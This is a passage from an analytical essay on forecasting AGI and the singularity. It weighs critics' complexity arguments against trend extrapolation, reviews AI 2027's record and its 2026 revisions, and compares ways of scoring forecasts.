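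The prediction in this part of their case has held up badly. Language models in 2026 hold long conversations on almost any subject. AI systems have also produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that was not in any collection of past conversations. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep the core argument unchanged in the second edition and maintain that it applies to models such as ChatGPT.

If conversation comes from a complex system, then people have modelled the output of such a system well enough to be useful, and the fourth premise is too strong. Today's models may instead succeed only because useful conversation doesn't require a model of the whole system, but in that case other abilities may not require one either.

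Landgrebe and Smith can still say that no AGI exists, but AI's current shortcomings don't show that it never will. Models remain weak at research tasks that need judgment, and a theorem-proving program doesn't find food in a changing landscape, as a crow does. People who expect AI to keep improving also expect it to have shortcomings today. To support "not ever", they would need to name a task on which progress has stopped for a reason that more training can't remove, and their best candidate was conversation.

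### Computational complexity

A different argument uses "complexity" in the sense of computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. With 10 cities there are 181,440 possible routes, and with 20 there are about 61 quadrillion.

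The two kinds of complexity can occur separately. In the travelling salesman problem, the cities don't move or adapt, yet finding the best route can take an impractical amount of computing. A pinball machine has few parts and each bounce is easy to compute, but nobody can predict the twelfth bounce. Predicting a chaotic system for twice as long requires about twice as many digits of precision in the starting point, which a computer could easily handle but no instrument can measure.

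Critics use computational complexity to argue that a more intelligent AI would gain little. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs their argument from essays by Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold. According to these critics, most important problems belong to classes in which the computation required grows steeply with the size of the problem, so even an AI with far more computing power could solve only slightly larger problems than people can. Solving these would bring only slightly larger rewards, so even many such AIs would change little.

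Naam applied this to self-improvement by assuming that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. He calculated that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. This is inconsistent with his example, because on the same scale the team could only have built an AI as intelligent as itself. His follow-up post starts instead with designers of intelligence 1 who can build an AI of intelligence 2. Under the same assumption, that AI could build one of 2.83, and later generations would reach 3.36 and 3.67 before levelling off at 4.

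The ceiling of 4 appears because every generation starts from scratch with the same time and hardware. If each generation instead continues its predecessor's work, the total work still rises with the square of intelligence, but the work done per year also rises with intelligence. Intelligence then grows by the same amount each year, without a ceiling. Naam's conclusion that no runaway occurs still holds, as long as the square law is right and nobody adds hardware. He offered the square law only as an illustration, and no theorem establishes how hard it is to design a mind.

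*Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes the more general argument at almost every step. The theorems usually concern perfect solutions to the worst cases, but imperfect solutions are often good enough. Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest. Chess and Go are hard in the same sense, and computers have long beaten the best human players at both. The essay also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that these limits would plausibly apply to brains as well as computers. Machines would therefore only need better imperfect methods than people have in order to outperform them.

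Small advantages can also bring large rewards. A chess player who sees slightly further than an opponent may win nearly every game. But the essay goes too far in claiming that any one of its objections destroys the argument. Steeply rising difficulty can still slow AI down, even if it doesn't stop AI from surpassing people. The argument also depends on a claim about how difficulty rises, so it is itself a mechanistic extrapolation and doesn't support the view that the future is unpredictable.

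### Unpredictability in both directions

Suppose a critic shows that AI progress really is too complex to predict. Any forecaster should then be less confident, including one who expects no singularity. An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Two forecasters both think AGI is as likely to arrive within 20 years as later. The confident one thinks that the true waiting time is probably within a factor of 1.5 of that figure. The other takes complexity seriously and uses a factor of 3. If both use a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the factor as one standard deviation, they get these chances:

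| AGI arrives | Confident forecaster | Uncertain forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 0.03% | 10% |
| Within 10 years | 4% | 26% |
| After more than 40 years | 4% | 26% |
| After more than 80 years | 0.03% | 10% |

Complexity adds uncertainty, which makes very early and very late arrivals more likely by the same amount. Critics therefore can't use complexity to argue only for a later arrival.

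By this standard, Landgrebe and Smith's "not ever" is the most confident forecast in the debate. It is a forecast, although they would say they have shown an impossibility, because without a proof it depends on nobody ever finding a better way to model complex systems, or a way to do without such a model. That is a prediction about future knowledge, which Popper thought nobody could make. The Buffalo announcement of their book opens with Elon Musk's 2020 claim that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. The failure of that claim is a reason to distrust such confident dates, but it doesn't make "never" any more likely to be right. Allen and Greaves were more careful. They allowed that a singularity might happen one day and said only that it would be "a very long time coming".

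Unpredictability doesn't weaken all forecasts equally, however. "A singularity in 2045" describes one unusual outcome at one date, while "no singularity by 2045" covers stagnation, steady progress, war, regulation and much else. Someone who knew almost nothing would have good reason to consider the second more likely. But complexity doesn't justify giving the first a probability of zero, or moving from "nobody can know" to "it won't happen". To justify a probability close to zero, a critic needs evidence of an obstacle, such as a measured shortage of compute or a research loop too weak to sustain itself, and that evidence comes from the same models and trends that the critic distrusts.

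## How the forecasts and their critics have done

Anyone can partly test whether technology is too complex to forecast by extending a trend from the data available in some past year and comparing the result with what happened next.

### How well cost trends predicted later costs

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran this test on products as different as transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They started with yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had become significantly cheaper. Nuclear electricity and crude oil were among the 13 they dropped. They treated each cost as a random walk with drift:

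y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n(t) is a random shock. In a random walk, the cost carries on from wherever the last shock left it, so shocks add up. An ordinary trend line instead assumes that the cost returns to the line after a bad year.

For every possible starting year, Farmer and Lafond averaged the five latest yearly changes, extended that average up to 20 years ahead and compared it with the real costs. This method, called hindcasting, gave them 6,391 forecasts. Some technologies are much noisier than others, so they divided each error by the size of a typical yearly shock, K. If the shocks are independent, the squared error of a forecast t years ahead, based on m yearly changes, should average about

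t + t²/m

The first term comes from unpredictable future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the drift, an error whose effect on the forecast grows every year. For m = 6 and t = 6, the formula gives 6 + 36/6 = 12, half from each source. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same six changes, so the full formula multiplies the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which raises 12 to 20.

Solar module prices, for example, fell by about 10% a year, with a K of 0.15. If a module costs $1 today, the central forecast for six years later is 55 cents. If the forecast is based on only six yearly changes, an error of typical size puts the price anywhere from 28 cents to $1.07, so the forecaster can't be confident that it will fall. With 33 yearly changes, the range narrows to between 36 and 83 cents.

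The actual errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies, because good years tend to follow good years. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model fitted well. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no significant bias, but further ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

This is a good record for such a simple method, though the choice of technologies makes it look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full history to decide whether to keep it, so the sample favours technologies whose costs kept falling, and a forecaster at the time wouldn't have known which ones those were.

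Wright's law adds a cause to the cost trend by relating cost to the total number of units produced so far, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the law forecasts only slightly better than extending the trend over time. The two methods usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. That makes sense, because they give nearly the same forecast when production grows at a steady rate.

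### Why AI records are too short

METR's time horizons go back to 2019, which gives about seven yearly changes, but the faster trend since 2024 has only two or three. The full formula includes the factor (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes, so the expected squared error is infinite when m = 3. Testing more models from the same years would help measure the noise but would barely improve the estimate of the drift, which depends only on the first and last readings.

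The records are short partly because AI systems keep outgrowing the tests. A chemical company can measure the price of polystyrene the same way for decades, but a benchmark that was hard for models in 2023 may be useless by 2026. Each replacement either starts a new series or requires converting the old scores.

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are noisier, with a K of roughly three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. If this held for AI time horizons, a milestone date forecast six years ahead from six yearly changes would typically be off by about two and a half to three and a half years in either direction. This estimate is rough because the relationship comes from data on costs, and even DNA sequencing, the fastest case, improved more slowly than time horizons have. But a date for AGI based on such data, with a margin of a few months, would be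 far more precise than past trends support.

### *AI 2027* against events

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, in which AI automates coding and then AI research by 2027, setting off an intelligence explosion. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, published another scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who didn't check the date could mistake the 2021 scenario for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has worked with Kokotajlo's group, so this is not an independent assessment. The group also predicted in spring 2025 that time horizons would grow faster than METR's original seven-month doubling. Astral Codex Ten reported within days that OpenAI's newest models were on the faster curve,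 and later data have supported the prediction.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's review, found that nearly everything the *AI 2027* scenario predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. The reviewer added that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland themselves graded the 2025 predictions in a post listed on the AI Futures Project website. They concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, 24 months of events in the scenario would take 37 months.

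The single figure combined very different results. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI companies' revenue had reached 80% of the prediction, but "uplift", or how much AI speeds up AI research, had reached only 17%. The overall grade came mostly from benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. A member of the forecasting team replied that revenue had since passed the prediction.

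The low score for uplift partly reflects a starting estimate that was too high. The AI Futures Project explained that it had published the scenario before METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. It now thinks uplift in late 2025 was about as large as it had originally estimated for early 2025.

By November 2026 the results had almost reversed. On METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, but task length was well behind. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario forecast that AI would by then complete tasks that take a person months, whereas METR's newest suite puts the length at about a week. Two months is about eight times as long as a week, or three doublings, so at METR's latest rate the forecast was roughly eleven months too early.

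If both measurements are right, AI began to speed up research while the tasks it could do were still much shorter than the scenario's forecasters had thought necessary. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had similarly moved towards thinking that AI is useful at a lower level of capability.

### The revision of November 2026

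The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times. Its December 2025 model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little change in August. In it, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also admitted that their old method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knew what time horizon, if any, would amount to full automation.

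Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down much. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Lifland wrote that his median for the superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

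They took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had given a chance of less than 4% to a speed-up that large by November. To get new dates, they used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
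| Extending the growth of "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of their gains | Mid-2028 |

The six dates agree well, but they aren't all independent. Several methods use data from Anthropic or its employees, and METR considered the employees' estimates very weak evidence. The date from Davidson's model assumes that software progress alone can cause an intelligence explosion, and much of the dispute is about whether it can.

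The February date also depends on runs that were very unlikely under the model. Keeping only those runs is a legitimate way to update on new data if the model's structure is right and only its numbers were wrong. But Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons the model had been wrong, including faults in its structure, and reached no strong conclusion. When they added an estimate of 1.2 for May 2026 as a second condition, the forecast moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most runs selected on the November figure alone.

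### Good updating or a sensitive model

A forecaster who sees something they gave a 4% chance should change their mind, but how much depends on how reliable the observation is. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that research feedback is strong. They give METR a 60% chance of reporting a speed-up of about 1.7 if feedback is strong and a 1% chance if it is weak, so the overall chance of such a report is about 4%. If METR does report it, the forecaster's probability of strong feedback should rise from 5% to 76%. If measurement problems could produce the same report 10% of the time even with weak feedback, the probability should rise only to 24%.

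METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has risen by a factor of 1.3 to 3, which allows for the second case. If the factor is 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, which would have surprised few people. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Moving the date earlier was therefore reasonable, but the evidence for moving it by three years is much weaker. The largest shift towards later dates, in December 2025, and the largest towards earlier ones, in November 2026, both depended heavily on how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the research itself. This speedup is one of the worst-measured quantities in the field, and new estimates of it move the forecast by years, so the forecast needs a wider margin of error than a median conveys.

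Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks the forecasters should have revised their dates months sooner, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing about their own progress. He asks whether the forecasters are really so sensitive to a few points on a graph. He also thinks some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. His complaint suggests checking whether a forecaster's dates keep moving in the same direction, because a forecaster who can anticipate the next revision should make it now. All three revisions in 2026 moved the dates earlier, but three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of a bias.

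The choice of model can affect a forecast as much as new data can. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a simpler version of the AI Futures model on METR's website. It had only eight adjustable parameters and predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Its assumptions are easier to check, but it presumably would not have predicted the November figures either.

### Kurzweil, surveys and other forecasters

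Kurzweil's predictions can be checked over a longer period, because in 1999 he listed many of them with dates. In 2010 he graded his 147 predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions independently, and they found those for 2009 about evenly split between right and wrong. In 2020 Armstrong divided the predictions for 2019 into 105 statements and gave them to 34 volunteers, who judged more than half to be clearly false. Kurzweil's forecasts thus did worse over twenty years than over ten. They also did much worse when someone else graded them, which is a reason for caution about the 65% that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave their own scenario, although they graded themselves much more strictly than Kurzweil did.

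Surveyed experts have tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In its June report, the same kind of panel forecast AGI, under a demanding definition, for 2050, assuming it arrives this century. In July 2026, the forecast on the site Metaculus for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. Neither forecast can be scored yet. The experts' underestimates of benchmark progress don't prove that 2050 is too late, because the experts may be right that progress on real work will lag far behind progress on benchmarks.

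Greenblatt's record is useful because he has acknowledged errors in both directions. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research before 2028 because 2025 hadn't brought the unusually fast progress he had thought quite plausible. He later wrote that he had expected AI's time horizon on large software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but it turned out to be about twenty times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he thought the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, a much smaller gap than the factors of 33 and 41 that Naam calculated at 80% success.

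### The critics' record

Critics have made fewer testable predictions, and many of those have failed. Scott Alexander collects several in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noticed that GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two others. Alexander argued that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 solved the problem the following year. In 2023 Pinker pointed to another simple failure of reasoning and wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". He didn't specify a measure, but the time horizon has grown exponentially since then.

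Alexander is Pinker's opponent and chose the examples, so they don't represent everything sceptics have said, but they illustrate the common mistake of treating a current failure as a limit. Landgrebe and Smith made this mistake about conversation. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has given a good reason to expect that just below human level. A critic who does have such a reason, such as a shortage of data, can use it to predict when progress will level off, and others can then test the prediction.

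Predictions of a slump have done no better. Jin and colleagues put the peak of AI's growth in 2024, but measured capabilities have accelerated since then. According to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, concluded early in 2026 that AI was in a slump. Wiblin soon withdrew that conclusion, after programmers had seen what agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 could do. Naam saw no sign of acceleration in September, but METR reported signs of it in November, based partly on evidence from models that outsiders couldn't see.

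The critics' best prediction concerns the wider economy. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoted one expert on "the enormous inertia in the real world that will delay complete societal change". The share of American firms that use AI has risen slowly, and employment and productivity have changed little so far. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was also less accurate about society than about technology. According to Second Thoughts, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters has acknowledged that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

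Few critics who expected slow change gave a figure for how slow it would be, and some economic evidence counts against them, since AI companies' revenue exceeded even the prediction in *AI 2027*. Revenue growth is also the critics' clearest example of a trend that cannot continue. At one point in 2026, Anthropic's revenue was growing fast enough to multiply by 85 in a year. Twyman reports Wiblin's calculation that at this rate the company's revenue would equal world output by early 2028.

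### How to score both camps

The forecasters who extrapolate have been more specific, though some are less specific than they seem. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", which Amodei describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but had to make the claim more precise to test it, and considered it unlikely to come true. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said in November that there was "a reasonable chance" of a deadly disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. He gave a date but no probability, and since he never called these outcomes likely, he would not be proved wrong if neither happened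 by May.

The AI Futures Project gives dates, probabilities and definitions, which makes its forecasts easier to prove wrong than almost anyone else's in the debate. Its main milestone is still hard to check, because it depends on whether a company would prefer one hypothetical research team to another. A deliberate slowdown in AI development would also prevent the forecast from being scored.

The prediction that AGI will never arrive is at the other extreme, because it can't be confirmed however long we wait, and only a working AGI could refute it. A critic who says "not by 2030" makes a prediction that will be settled by that date. Naam also makes a testable claim when he argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, because the next set of records from OpenAI or Google could show it closing.

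A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. One surprise is weak evidence about calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 25 independent events a 4% chance each should expect one of them to happen, so Kokotajlo's 4% isn't proof of a bad model.

One way to compare two forecasters is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, the middle of the AI Futures range, and a critic gives 5%. The forecaster scores 0.25 whether or not it happens, while the critic scores 0.0025 if it doesn't and 0.9025 if it does.

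| Outcome | Forecaster who said 50% | Critic who said 5% |
|---|---|---|
| It happens | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

The critic scores better on average if the true chance of the event is below 27.5%. The first forecaster gets the same score whether or not the event happens, while the critic gets an almost perfect score if it doesn't happen and a bad one if it does. A critic who doesn't give a number can't be scored this way.

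A single question about 2028 won't show who is well calibrated. Both camps would need to answer many questions that resolve within a year or so. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited people to predict that year's benchmark scores, company revenues, research speed-up and public opinion. Similar questions about how many firms use AI, or how long it takes to finish real assignments, would test the critics' strongest claims.
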